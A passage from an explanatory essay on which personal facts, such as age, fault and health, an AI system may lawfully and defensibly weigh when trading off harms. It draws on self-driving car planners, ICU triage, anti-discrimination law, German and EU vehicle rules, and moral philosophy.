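# Which facts about people an AI may lawfully weigh when it must trade off harms

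## What does it mean for an AI to weigh a fact about a person?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems help decide who bears a risk, or who gets help when there is not enough for everyone. Such a decision is a harm tradeoff, because protecting or helping one person leaves another with more risk or less help. An attribute is any fact about a person that such a system could use, whether the system observed it, read it in a record or inferred it. Attributes include age, sex, race, disability, health, wealth and fault for an accident, and the law treats them very differently from one another. A few of the relevant rules are specific to self-driving cars or the rationing of medical care. Most belong to general anti-discrimination law, which legislators wrote largely with employers, landlords and shops in mind.

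Suppose an obstacle suddenly blocks a self-driving car's lane. The car can swerve left toward a cyclist or right toward a pedestrian, and either path could end in a collision. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) published an open-source planner for such choices and tested it in simulation. The planner generates many possible paths, calculates the risk to every road user on each one, picks the path that scores best, and repeats the process at the next time step.

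A hospital faces a similar problem, with more time to decide, when it has one free intensive-care bed and two patients who need it. A score computed from their records puts one of them first.

In the third case, an official in a flooded town asks a language model whether to evacuate five young people or six old people first. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with nearly the same question, in which models had to choose which of two groups "are saved from death". When the choice was between five young people and six old people, DeepSeek by default chose to save the six old people.

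### The sum behind the choice

All three choices fit one general form. For each option, the AI multiplies three numbers for every person affected: the probability that the person comes to harm, the severity of that harm, and a value weight, which makes harm to one person count for more or less than the same harm to another. It then adds up the results and chooses the option with the lowest total.

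expected harm of an option = sum over the people affected of (probability × severity × value weight)

If everyone has a value weight of 1, everyone counts equally. The hospital case fits if "harm" includes what happens to the patient who does not get the bed. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) describes automated decisions in much the same way, except that its decision-maker maximises utility (how good each outcome is for the decision-maker) multiplied by probability.

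Geisslinger and colleagues compute the first two factors explicitly. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The severity, on a scale from 0 to 1, comes from a statistical model fitted to US crash data. Its inputs are the masses and speeds of the two parties, the angle of the collision and the area of impact. The model has separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They left out age, gender and quality of life, partly to comply with ethics committees and with the law in many countries.

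A real planner may do more than add up risks. Theirs includes one term that penalises unequal risks, another that penalises the worst possible harm however unlikely, and a ceiling on acceptable risk that the car may exceed only when it has no other path. They left the weight of each principle to public agreement.

Deciding who counts among the "people affected" is also a choice. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compares a planner that considers only the car's own risk with one that considers only other road users' risk and one that considers both. In the formula, the first planner gives everyone outside the car a value weight of zero. In the simulations, considering both reduced the overall risk in the scene. Geisslinger and colleagues also compared their own planner with a selfish one in 2,000 simulated scenarios. Among the highest risks that arose, the car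 itself faced about as much risk under their planner as under the selfish one, while other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less.

A language model that answers in words need not calculate any such sum, but its choices can still imply a value weight. If whoever stays behind will certainly die, a model that saves five young people instead of six old ones is choosing as if one young life counted for more than 1.2 old ones, because 5 × 1.2 = 6. Either equal weights or a mild preference for the young would lead a model to save the six, so a single answer does not reveal much.

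### Four ways for age to matter

This version of the car example uses invented numbers. The cyclist on the left is 30 years old and the pedestrian on the right is 75. The car has a 10 percent chance of hitting the cyclist if it goes left and an 8 percent chance of hitting the pedestrian if it goes right. Either way, the other person is safe. The system sets the severity of a collision at 0.5 for both people and gives both a value weight of 1. The expected harm is 0.10 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.050 on the left path and 0.08 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.040 on the right. The car goes right because the expected harm is lower there, and the calculation doesn't use either person's age.

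Next, the developers raise the pedestrian's severity to 0.7 because the same impact injures an older body more badly. The expected harm of the right path is now 0.056, so the car goes left. Here age is a predictor, an attribute that helps to estimate how likely or how severe a harm or benefit will be. If the estimate is accurate, the change helps the system predict the effects of a collision. It doesn't treat a 75-year-old as mattering more than a 30-year-old.

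Someone then adds an instruction that harm to a person over 70 counts for 0.8 of the same harm to anyone else, perhaps because that person has fewer years left. The expected harm on the right-hand path falls to 0.08 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.045, and the car again steers toward the pedestrian. Age is now a value weight. Crash data can show whether 0.7 is a good estimate of severity, but no data could show that 0.8 is correct, because it is a judgment about whose harm matters more.

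Suppose the developers now delete age from the system and attach both numbers, the 0.7 and the 0.8, to walking slowly. The pedestrian walks slowly, so the system computes the same total and chooses the same path. Walking pace has become a proxy, a neutral-looking attribute that stands in for a protected one. But pace also has a legitimate use, because a slow walker takes longer to clear the lane, which raises the chance of a collision. Cases like this are hard to judge from outside, since knowing that the system uses pace doesn't show whether it uses it to estimate that risk or as a substitute for age.

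Age can also affect the decision through error. In the version where age only predicts severity, the correct totals are 0.050 on the left and 0.056 on the right, so the car should go left. But suppose the car's vision system was trained on images that showed few people with a stoop or a walking frame, and it estimates the chance of hitting the pedestrian at 5 percent when the true figure is 8 percent. The total on the right then appears to be 0.035, and the car goes right, toward the pedestrian, even though no one decided that older people should count for less.

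| How age enters | Left path (cyclist, 30) | Right path (pedestrian, 75) | Car goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.10 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.050 | 0.08 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.040 | right |
| As a predictor | 0.050 | 0.08 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.056 | left |
| As a value weight as well | 0.050 | 0.08 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.045 | right |
| Through a proxy (walking pace) | 0.050 | 0.08 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.045 | right |
| Through error | 0.050 | 0.05 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.035 | right |

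(All numbers invented.)

Weighing the pedestrian's age protects them in one row and exposes them to harm in another, so asking only whether a system "uses age" reveals little.

Sargeant and Magnusson make the error route precise by defining estimation error as the estimated probability minus the true one, which here is −0.03 for the pedestrian and zero for the cyclist. They propose that the average error should be the same across protected groups, among people who are alike in the respects that may legitimately count. This is hard to check because nobody observes the true probability. Geisslinger and colleagues warn that any bias in their risk model automatically influences the planner's decisions. A system can also err in its target variable, the quantity its builders designed it to predict. For example, a hospital score may forecast a patient's medical costs very well but still be a poor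 measure of how ill the patient is.

Other attributes can enter the calculation in the same ways. The planner that excludes age does include fault. Geisslinger and colleagues give each road user a responsibility value between 0 and just under 1, and subtract that share of the person's risk from the term that sums everyone's risk. A pedestrian with a responsibility value of 0.2, for stepping out against a red light, would in effect have a value weight of 0.8 in that term, the same discount the invented pedestrian got for being 75. The remaining terms still count the person's risk in full. Motorised road users carry a small responsibility value however well they behave, because their mass makes traffic more dangerous.

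Outsiders who cannot inspect a system can run a counterfactual audit, which changes one attribute in an otherwise identical case and checks whether the decision changes. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) applies this method to language models that sort emergency patients by urgency. Its main test switches the patient's gender and first name but keeps the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies unchanged. It excludes pregnancy, prostate complaints and other conditions for which the switch would make no clinical sense. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) instructs the model to go by clinical severity alone, then adds a single phrase about the patient, for instance about insurance or housing, so that any change in the urgency score is due to that phrase.

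This kind of audit can show that a fact influences the result, but not how. If changing a person's age shifts the result, the AI could be using age to set a value weight or to make a medical prediction. When the AI uses a proxy for age, such as walking speed, an unchanged result is only weak evidence that age has no influence. For example, relabeling the slow-walking pedestrian as 30 leaves the sum at 0.045.

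### The legal vocabulary

An attribute is protected when a law restricts decisions based on it. The list varies from law to law. The United Kingdom's *Equality Act 2010* protects race, sex, age, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employment, covers race, color, religion, sex and national origin.

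Disparate treatment is the US term for treating a person less favourably than others because of a protected attribute. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a dispute over promotion exams for firefighters, the U.S. Supreme Court (2009) described it as intentional discrimination and said that a person suing on this ground under Title VII must prove a discriminatory intent or motive.

The nearest British and European term is direct discrimination. The *Equality Act 2010* defines it as treating someone less favourably "because of a protected characteristic", and the EU's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) uses similar words for racial or ethnic origin. The match with the US term is imperfect because, as Sargeant and Magnusson stress, intention is irrelevant under UK law, and a criterion that corresponds exactly to a protected attribute counts as that attribute.

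In US law, disparate impact is the unjustified unequal effect of a neutral rule on a protected group. The Supreme Court has said that Title VII forbids practices with this effect "in some cases", even if nobody intended to discriminate.

Indirect discrimination is the counterpart in the UK and the EU. It occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people who share a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage, and whoever applies it cannot justify it. Justification requires a legitimate aim and proportionate means, or "appropriate and necessary" means in the EU directive's wording.

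The US and Europe are diverging on this last idea. In December 2025 the US Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations it funds (Federal Register, *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations*, 2025). Six months later, the department's Office of Legal Counsel called the federal employment agency's approach unconstitutional because that approach allows liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent (*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, 2026). The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review explains in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

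### Lawful, justified, and where

Whether a system may lawfully weigh an attribute is a separate question from whether it should, and either answer can be yes when the other is no. Sargeant and Magnusson imagine a lender whose algorithm rejects people for owning an Android phone. Many would call that unfair, but UK law does not forbid it, since neither spending habits nor poverty is a protected attribute. Sex was a statistically grounded predictor of insurance risk, but in 2012 the European Court of Justice stopped insurers in the EU from using it.

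The legal answer also depends on who is deciding. UK anti-discrimination law binds governments, employers, landlords and providers of goods and services, among others. It does not govern whom a private person befriends or marries, and it probably would not apply to a boat owner who asks a chatbot which neighbours to pick up first. Other rules apply to carmakers, such as Germany's ban on weighting people by personal characteristics when a car cannot avoid endangering someone's life.

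Setting and country matter just as much. In the hospital bed example, the EU directive and UK law both ban a score that marks patients down for their race. If the score marks them down for being over 70, that is direct discrimination in the UK unless the hospital can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The *Equality Act 2010* allows this defence for age but not for race or sex. EU law bans age discrimination at work but has no equivalent rule for healthcare, so a patient over 70 in an EU country has to rely on national law. A 2008 proposal would add such a rule, along with protection for disability, religion or belief and sexual orientation, but every member state must agree to it. Three delegations still had general reservations in November 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Council Directive on implementing the principle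 of equal treatment* (2025). Ireland, which holds the Council's presidency in the second half of 2026, made agreement one of its aims, as EPR's *Irish Presidency to Promote Employment of Persons with Disabilities* reports.

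## Why would anyone want age, health or fault to count?

Many people would defend, on moral grounds, some of the choices that discrimination law restricts. In *The Value of Life*, the philosopher Harris (1985) imagines one free place on a kidney dialysis programme and two patients who need it: a friendless 70-year-old widower and a 40-year-old mother of three young children. Harris expects many readers to prefer the mother. They might do so because she is younger, because she probably has longer to live, or because her children depend on her, but the case can't show which.

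Those reasons can favor different patients, as an invented case shows. Ruth is 72 and Daniel is 38. A car crash has injured them both, and the hospital has one intensive-care bed. Whoever gets it will survive, and the other will die. If saved, Ruth can expect to live 12 more years, and Daniel, who has a lung disease, can expect 6. Daniel caused the crash by texting while driving. He has two small children, and Ruth lives alone.

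### Years of life

The argument for prognosis is that medicine exists to give people longer and better lives, so a scarce bed should go to the patient who would benefit most. Ruth would gain 12 years and Daniel 6, so Ruth gets the bed. Health economists usually count in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year of pain or disability counts for less than a year in good health. That would widen Ruth's lead. A hospital that knew only their ages would have guessed that Daniel had 40 years left and chosen him, but on this argument age is only a way to estimate prognosis, which the hospital already knows.

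Harris objects that Daniel wants to live out the rest of his life just as much as Ruth does, however short it will be. Daniel's disease has already taken decades from him. If he also loses the bed because of it, he suffers a second injustice because of the first. *Are QALYs Discriminatory?* (2009) replies to a later paper in which Harris calls the use of QALYs unjust discrimination. The reply points out that, on Harris's view, postponing the deaths of two 90-year-olds by a month matters more than giving a teenager scores of extra years. It describes it as strange to insist that lives have equal value without asking how much each person stands to gain. This argument is hard to reject when the choice is between a month and several decades, but it is weaker when the choice is between 6 years and 12.

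Adding up years of life has odd results of its own. Harris compares a drug that gives 121,000 people one more month each with one that gives 1,000 people ten more years each. The first adds 121,000 months and the second 120,000, so a planner who maximises the total must fund the first. Most people would surely fund the second, which suggests they care about large gains to individuals as well as the total.

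### A fair innings

Harris also sets out an argument for the young that doesn't depend on how long they have left. Suppose 70 years is a reasonable life, a "fair innings". Anyone who dies earlier misses part of a fair share, and any years after 70 are a bonus. Everyone under 70 should therefore have an equal chance of reaching that age, and people over 70 should give way when the hospital cannot save everyone. On this argument, Daniel gets the bed, although he would gain half as many years as Ruth.

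The economist Alan Williams tried to make the idea measurable. His *Intergenerational Equity* (1997) describes a common feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health and that anyone who gets more is "living on borrowed time". His *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse* (2001) adds that this feeling might justify favouring the young more than counting years alone would.

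Williams proposed asking the public how much more. Each person chooses between two options for two groups of equal size, with life expectancies of 78 and 73 years. Option A gives everyone two more years. Option B gives the worse-off group four more years and the better-off group nothing. The interviewer then gradually reduces the gain in B until the person switches to A.

The point at which a person switches between options A and B shows how much weight they give to a year for the worse-off group. If a year for the better-off group counts as 1 and a year for the worse-off group counts as w, option A, which gives each group two years, is worth 2w + 2. Option B, which gives g years to the worse-off group only, is worth g × w, so it is better when w is greater than 2 ÷ (g − 2). Someone who prefers B at four years has a w above 1, and someone who still prefers it at three years has a w above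 2. At two years, B is not better at any weight, because the worse-off group gets the same under both options. A person who still chose B would be denying the better-off group two years just to narrow the gap.

Daniel's 6 years outweigh Ruth's 12 only if each of his years counts more than twice as much as one of hers. So the person who sticks with B at three years would also give Daniel the bed if the same weight applied here. It may not, since Williams expects such weights to vary with context. He suggests repeating the experiment with women as the longer-lived group and men as the shorter-lived. Anyone who gives extra weight to people with shorter lives must then say whether a man's year should count for more than a woman's.

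Harris raises a different difficulty. If a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old both need the last dialysis place, the argument implies a coin toss, because neither has reached 70. But the 30-year-old can object that the other patient has already had ten more years, and so a fairer innings than hers. If that objection is sound, the younger patient always gets priority and the threshold falls toward zero. One answer is that only a full span counts. If most people need seven minutes to run a mile, a runner given four minutes is no better off than one given three. Harris doesn't think the comparison quite holds, because people also value how far they got.

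Harris would give each person's wish to go on living the same respect, however long they are expected to live, unless one has clearly had a fair innings and the other clearly has not. His rule would therefore save Daniel because Ruth has had a fair innings and he has not, whatever his prognosis. But the rule depends on how long a full life is, and lifespans keep lengthening. Hazra, writing when 125 million people were 80 or older, revisited Williams's argument and challenged the idea that longer lives place an unfair burden on the young.

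### Fault and the two motorcyclists

Daniel chose to text while driving, and Ruth did nothing to cause her injuries. If one of them has to die, it seems fairer that it be Daniel, because he created the danger. Many people share some version of this thought. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 100 people which facts a kidney allocation policy should morally consider. Fifty-three named health behaviour such as diet or drug use, and five said it should not count. In a second survey, 289 people chose between pairs of fictional patients. They chose one patient, a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank, in 56 percent of the pairs that included that patient. The figure was only 44 percent for a 30-year-old who had drunk heavily and had skin cancer in remission.

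The main objection to counting fault is that blame has no obvious limit. As Williams notes, people who refuse to penalise smokers ask whether anyone would be blameless if every unhealthy habit counted. Those who favour penalties ask why people who looked after their health should lose resources to those who didn't. The penalty could also be out of proportion to the fault. Courts punish texting at the wheel, but not with death. They also hear the driver's side first, whereas a hospital or a car would have to judge fault in minutes or milliseconds.

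In a version of the problem involving self-driving cars, nobody has caused the crash, but the car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The helmeted rider is more likely to survive, so a car that minimises harm steers toward that rider. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, a chapter of the 2015 volume *Autonomes Fahren*, Lin objects that this penalises people for a responsible decision and may encourage some to ride without helmets.

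According to Gurney's *Crashing into the Unknown* (2016), a helmet cuts a rider's risk of death by at least 22 percent and the risk of brain injury by at least 41 percent. If a bare-headed rider would have a 50 percent chance of dying, a helmeted rider's chance is at most 39 percent. To spare the helmeted rider, the developers would have to value the bare-headed rider's life at less than 0.78 times the helmeted rider's, and even less if helmets cut the risk of death by more than 22 percent.

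Given these numbers, the worry about incentives looks weak to me. A rider who gave up that protection in every crash to avoid being the preferred target in a very rare one would be less safe overall.

The complaint about fairness doesn't depend on how often such crashes happen. It also shows that a predictor can seem unfair even when it is accurate and both riders have a value weight of 1.

Giving less weight to the rider without a helmet isn't clearly fair either, since riding without one mainly endangers the rider and is legal for many adults in the United States. When the robotics site Robohub polled its readers on choices like this one, they preferred random chance to an informed decision.

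Fault also comes in degrees. Gurney describes a child who runs across a mountain road and trips at the mouth of a tunnel, so that the car must either hit the child or kill its passenger by swerving into the wall. In a reader poll, 64 percent said the car should hit the child, and about a third of those gave the child's fault as their reason. Few people would blame a child for tripping as much as they would blame Daniel for texting, but a system that recorded only "in the road unlawfully" would treat the two alike.

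### Other people's needs

Daniel's children give the hospital another reason to save him. If he dies, two children lose their father, and a count of the harm to everyone affected should include their loss. Someone can accept this argument without thinking that parents are worth more than other people. The same reasoning favours a nurse who will recover in time to treat other victims of the same disaster.

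The weakness of counting other people's grief and needs is that it ranks lonely people lower, such as Harris's widower, who has no friends. Support for the idea is also thinner than for age or health. In the survey by Freedman and colleagues, 18 people said that dependants should count and 5 said they should not, while only 7 named a patient's contribution to society. For age, 80 said it should count and 10 said it should not, although the survey had mentioned age as an example.

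### Counting no personal fact

The view opposed to all these arguments is that Ruth and Daniel have equal worth and the hospital should toss a coin. The philosopher John Taurek went further in 1977. He said he would flip a coin even to choose between saving five strangers and saving one, because that gives each of the six an even chance and best expresses equal concern for them.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answered that equal concern leads to the opposite conclusion, because if each person counts for one, five people count for more than one. He also examined Taurek's argument from a case in which a rescuer can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. Taurek held that the second stranger may save his own arm, and that the rescuer ought to do whatever that stranger ought to do. The second claim is weak because a person may have a special permission to protect his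 own body that an outsider, such as a hospital or a carmaker, lacks.

Parfit's answer is about how many people to save, and it doesn't settle the choice between Ruth and Daniel. A system can save five people over one without knowing anything about who they are. Ignoring personal facts has a drawback in extreme cases. If Daniel would live for six more days instead of six years, the coin would still give him the same chance as Ruth.

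One popular way to settle such disputes is to ask what rule people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which person they will turn out to be. For Ruth and Daniel the answer depends on what the chooser cares about:

- Someone with an even chance of being either patient expects 6 more years if the bed goes to Ruth (half of 12), 3 if it goes to Daniel, and 4.5 with a coin. A chooser who wants the most years picks Ruth.
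- If Ruth gets the bed, the shorter of the two lives ends at 38. If Daniel gets it, the shorter life ends at 44. A chooser who wants to avoid the worst whole life picks Daniel.
- A chooser who wants nobody to be left without a chance picks the coin.

The veil removes self-interest from the choice but doesn't determine which of these aims is right. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* accepts that several values matter, compares utilitarian, egalitarian and contract-based approaches with fair-innings approaches, and builds an algorithm for allocating ventilators in a pandemic.

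### When discrimination is wrong

Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong, and the disagreement matters most when a generalisation about a group is accurate and using it would save lives. For example, Gurney quotes crash figures in which a woman is 28 percent more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old driver is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. If a car programmed to minimise deaths had to hit one of two other vehicles, it would therefore aim for the one carrying the man or the 20-year-old.

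Deborah Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, that is, treats them as lesser beings from a position of power. Whether an act demeans depends on its social meaning and history, whatever the decision-maker intended, so accuracy alone is no defence. Steering toward men because they survive more often probably demeans nobody. Sending disabled patients to the back of the queue comes much closer to demeaning them, even if the survival figures are right, because societies have long treated disabled people's lives as worth less.

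Benjamin Eidelson argues in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) that the wrong in discrimination is a failure of respect. A decision-maker can fail to respect people by giving their interests too little weight or by ignoring that they make their own choices. Using age to estimate how well a body withstands an impact need not do either. But if the hospital could easily find out what Daniel did, it would fail to respect him by inferring that he caused the crash from how often young men drive badly. Giving everyone over 70 a value weight of 0.8 looks like a plain failure to give people's interests equal weight. Defenders of the fair innings argument would answer that they give equal weight to whole lives rather than to the years that remain.

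Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's *Born Free and Equal?* (2014) argues that discrimination is wrong when it makes people worse off, and that harm to people who are already badly off counts for more. This account gives the most support to accurate generalisations, since the lives they save count directly in their favour. The harms they cause also count, including the fear and stigma that a group may suffer if it always loses. The account also lends some support to the fair innings argument, because a person who dies at 38 is worse off over a whole life than one who dies at 72.

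### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the largest attempt to find out what the public wants. Its website, which went online in June 2016, collected 39.6 million decisions from over two million people in 233 countries and territories. Each session showed 13 crashes that a self-driving car could not avoid, and the visitor chose which of two groups should die in each. The scenarios varied nine factors, including age, sex, fitness, social status, the number of people and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Because many factors changed at once, the researchers could estimate how much each one altered a character's chance of survival.

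Participants most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Participants also favoured people of higher status, such as executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and much stronger in a "Southern" cluster of mostly Latin American countries. The preference for high status followed the same pattern and was also stronger in countries with more economic inequality. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

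Visitors to the site were volunteers who could not choose to treat both groups equally. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) added that option. Of the people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent saved the women, but 97.9 percent of those who were also offered equal treatment chose it. About 80 percent wanted equal treatment for children and the elderly. Fault was the exception. In a second study with different wording, 53.1 percent still preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

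In a published reply, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the first version of the new option left out the word "kill", which made the option more attractive. They also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who set a slider for each factor and could leave it in the middle. Most still favoured the young, but on social status the most common answer was now to treat people equally. So the two teams agree that people reject social status as a factor when they can say so directly, but they still disagree about age.

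Even a perfect survey wouldn't settle what a car may do. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the website had forced visitors to choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to build it into cars. Williams, who wanted policy to follow the median person's view, would reply that officials need some basis for their weights and that philosophers' intuitions are no better. His reply works best for choosing the size of a weight that the law already permits. It can't show that the law permits a weight, because anti-discrimination law exists partly to protect people from majority preferences.

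Awad and colleagues warn that a government that refuses to favour children will have to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash the first time a self-driving car sacrifices a child. They don't claim that governments must follow the results.

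## What do the rules for self-driving cars forbid?

In June 2017, the Ethics Commission appointed by Germany's federal transport minister published twenty ethical rules for self-driving cars in *Automated and Connected Driving*. Rule 9 prohibits "any distinction based on personal features" in an unavoidable accident, including distinctions based on age, gender, and physical or mental constitution.

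Versions of that ban now bind makers of driverless cars in Germany and across the European Union. They clearly prohibit a car from valuing an old person's life less, but it is much less clear whether they also prohibit it from using age to estimate who would be hurt worse.

### From an ethics rule to a statute

Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission. Its members included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. They put three other things into Rule 9 besides the ban on distinguishing people by their features:

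- Nobody may "offset victims against one another", for example by sacrificing one person to save several.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice people who don't.

Rule 8 is more cautious. The commission thought that a choice between one life and another depends so heavily on the situation that nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical question. Its example was a driver on a hillside road who finds children playing ahead and can either hit them or go over the cliff. In a self-driving car, a programmer has already made the choice the driver would otherwise make about whether to accept his own death.

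The German government drew on these rules in the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), a bill that became law that July almost unchanged. It added section 1e to the Road Traffic Act. Under paragraph 2, number 2 of that section, a driverless car must obey the traffic rules without help and must have an accident-avoidance system that

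- (a) is designed to avoid and reduce harm;
- (b) takes account of the importance of different legal interests when it cannot avoid harming one or another, with human life at the top; and
- (c) provides for no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics when it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another.

If a car must hit either a parked van or a cyclist, (b) requires it to hit the van, because human life takes priority. If it must hit one of two cyclists, (c) forbids it to favour one for being younger, female or in better health. In the sum of probability, severity and value weight, this means developers may not vary the value weight according to who the person is.

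In the memorandum attached to the bill, the government gives age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics. It introduces them with the German word for "for instance", so the list is not exhaustive, and race and religion presumably count too. The government says it chose an abstract rule to set a framework for the programming because regulating dilemmas one by one would leave gaps.

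That choice leaves the Act vague. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), the last of whom had sat on the commission, point out in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* that the Act doesn't define personal characteristics. They doubt that obeying the law at a given moment is a characteristic like ethnicity or age, which leaves open whether a car may steer toward a jaywalker to spare someone who is crossing legally. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues does something close to this when it gives less weight to the risk to a road user who is at fault. The government's examples all describe what a person is rather than what they did, so the wording leaves some room for that weighting.

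The Act also leaves out the other parts of Rule 9. It neither bans offsetting victims against one another nor requires saving the larger number. Kriebitz and colleagues think it plausible that the Act follows the commission and the Constitutional Court in rejecting any offsetting of lives, but they want the legislature, not companies, to settle the point.

### Passengers and everyone else

A year later, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the decree on approving and operating driverless cars, dealt with a matter the Act had left open. If a car can save its occupants only by endangering the lives of people outside, it must not rank the outsiders' protection below the occupants'. A Mercedes representative had once suggested that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first, which this rule forbids.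 An amendment to the decree in May 2026 left the rule in place.

The formula therefore may not give an occupant a higher value weight than an outsider. A planner that considers only the car's own risk, like the selfish one in the simulations described earlier, would break this rule. One that considers only other people's risk would comply but would probably violate another provision of the decree, which gives occupants' safety the highest priority, alongside everyone else's. Giving occupants and outsiders equal weights satisfies both provisions.

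The decree also requires the car to follow section 1e both when it weighs risks and when it brakes or swerves. A developer therefore can't defend a forbidden weight on the grounds that it is part of the risk calculation.

The EU adopted nearly the same two rules in August 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires that a fully automated vehicle not provide for "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics" when a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, and that it not give people inside it priority over people outside it. The regulation covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves. Unlike German law, it also calls for the strategy for avoiding or softening a collision to take account of the vulnerability of the road users involved.

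### Human dignity and the hijacked plane

The German ban rests on the constitution. In its memorandum, the federal government cites the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1(1) of the Basic Law and the right to life in Article 2(2). These articles carry weight in this debate because of a case about hijacked aircraft. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let the armed forces shoot down a hijacked plane if the hijackers meant to use it as a weapon against people on the ground. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down on 15 February 2006. It held that killing innocent passengers to save others would degrade them to mere instruments of someone else's rescue, even though they would probably have died within minutes anyway. The court took a different view of planes with only the attackers on board, because the attackers had created the danger themselves.

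The judgment that the state may not sacrifice a planeload of people to save a full stadium implies fairly directly that the state can hardly approve a car that hits a 75-year-old to spare a 30-year-old on the grounds that the older life is worth less. It is less clear what the judgment means for a car that simply tries to hit as few people as possible.

The Ethics Commission distinguished the two situations because nobody knows who the victims will be when a programmer writes the code. Suppose six people use the same road, and one day a car must hit either one of them or the other five. If each is equally likely to be the one standing alone, each has a 5 in 6 chance of dying under a rule that sacrifices the group and a 1 in 6 chance under a rule that spares it. All six have reason to choose the second rule in advance. The commission compared such a rule to compulsory vaccination, which harms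 a few people nobody can identify beforehand but lowers the risk for everyone.

The commission attached the condition that the programming must reduce the risk to every road user equally. This condition may not hold in real traffic. A person who usually walks alone will be outside the larger group more often than a person who walks to school with thirty classmates, so the rule reduces the lone walker's risk less, or even increases it.

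The commission, however, refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and it called killing by an autonomous vehicle always wrong. It conceded that the answer might differ when several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many of them will survive. The members could not agree on this case and recommended further study.

Much therefore depends on who counts as "already in danger". This is easy to tell with a runaway tram, which will hit whoever is on its track unless somebody throws a switch. But a planner that generates many possible paths and picks a new one at every time step has no default path that the car would follow if the planner did nothing. It is therefore hard to say which people were already in danger and which were endangered by the choice of path.

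### Does the European Convention allow cars to count?

The constitutional objection is weaker outside Germany. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects life, but the Convention does not explicitly guarantee dignity, and there is a serious argument that Article 2 permits a rule of minimising casualties.

The argument starts from the state's duty to protect people from dangers it knows about, which includes regulating traffic. If driverless cars will sometimes have to choose between groups of people, a state remains responsible even if it makes no rule. Requiring cars to spare the larger group makes the state partly responsible for the deaths in the smaller one. Forbidding cars to spare the larger group means that more people die whom the cars could have saved. Having cars choose at random also leads to more deaths over time, and having no rule leaves the decision to manufacturers.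 Since each of these policies affects somebody's right to life, the state has to justify the one it adopts, and saving more people is a good justification.

The aircraft case is also a poor guide to car crashes. Shooting down a plane almost certainly kills everyone on board, whereas a car that swerves usually exposes someone to a risk they may escape or survive. The European Court of Human Rights gave weight to a similar point in *Finogenov v. Russia*, about the 2002 siege of a Moscow theatre. It accepted the decision to pump in gas that endangered both the hostages and their captors, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving.

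The comparison is imperfect, since the gas was meant to save the same people it endangered, whereas a pedestrian on the pavement gains nothing when a car swerves toward her. The exceptions in Article 2 don't fit either, because they cover arrests, riots and defence against violence. At most, the argument shows that the Convention neither requires nor forbids cars to minimise casualties, and that states probably have some freedom to decide.

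A car can count people without knowing anything else about them, so even a state that fully accepts this argument could keep the ban on using personal characteristics. The two rules conflict only when a personal characteristic, such as age, helps predict how many people will die.

### The older pedestrian

Gurney's threefold difference in the risk of death between drivers aged 70 and 20 can serve as a test case. The ratio may differ for pedestrians, but a factor of three is enough to show what effect the rule has.

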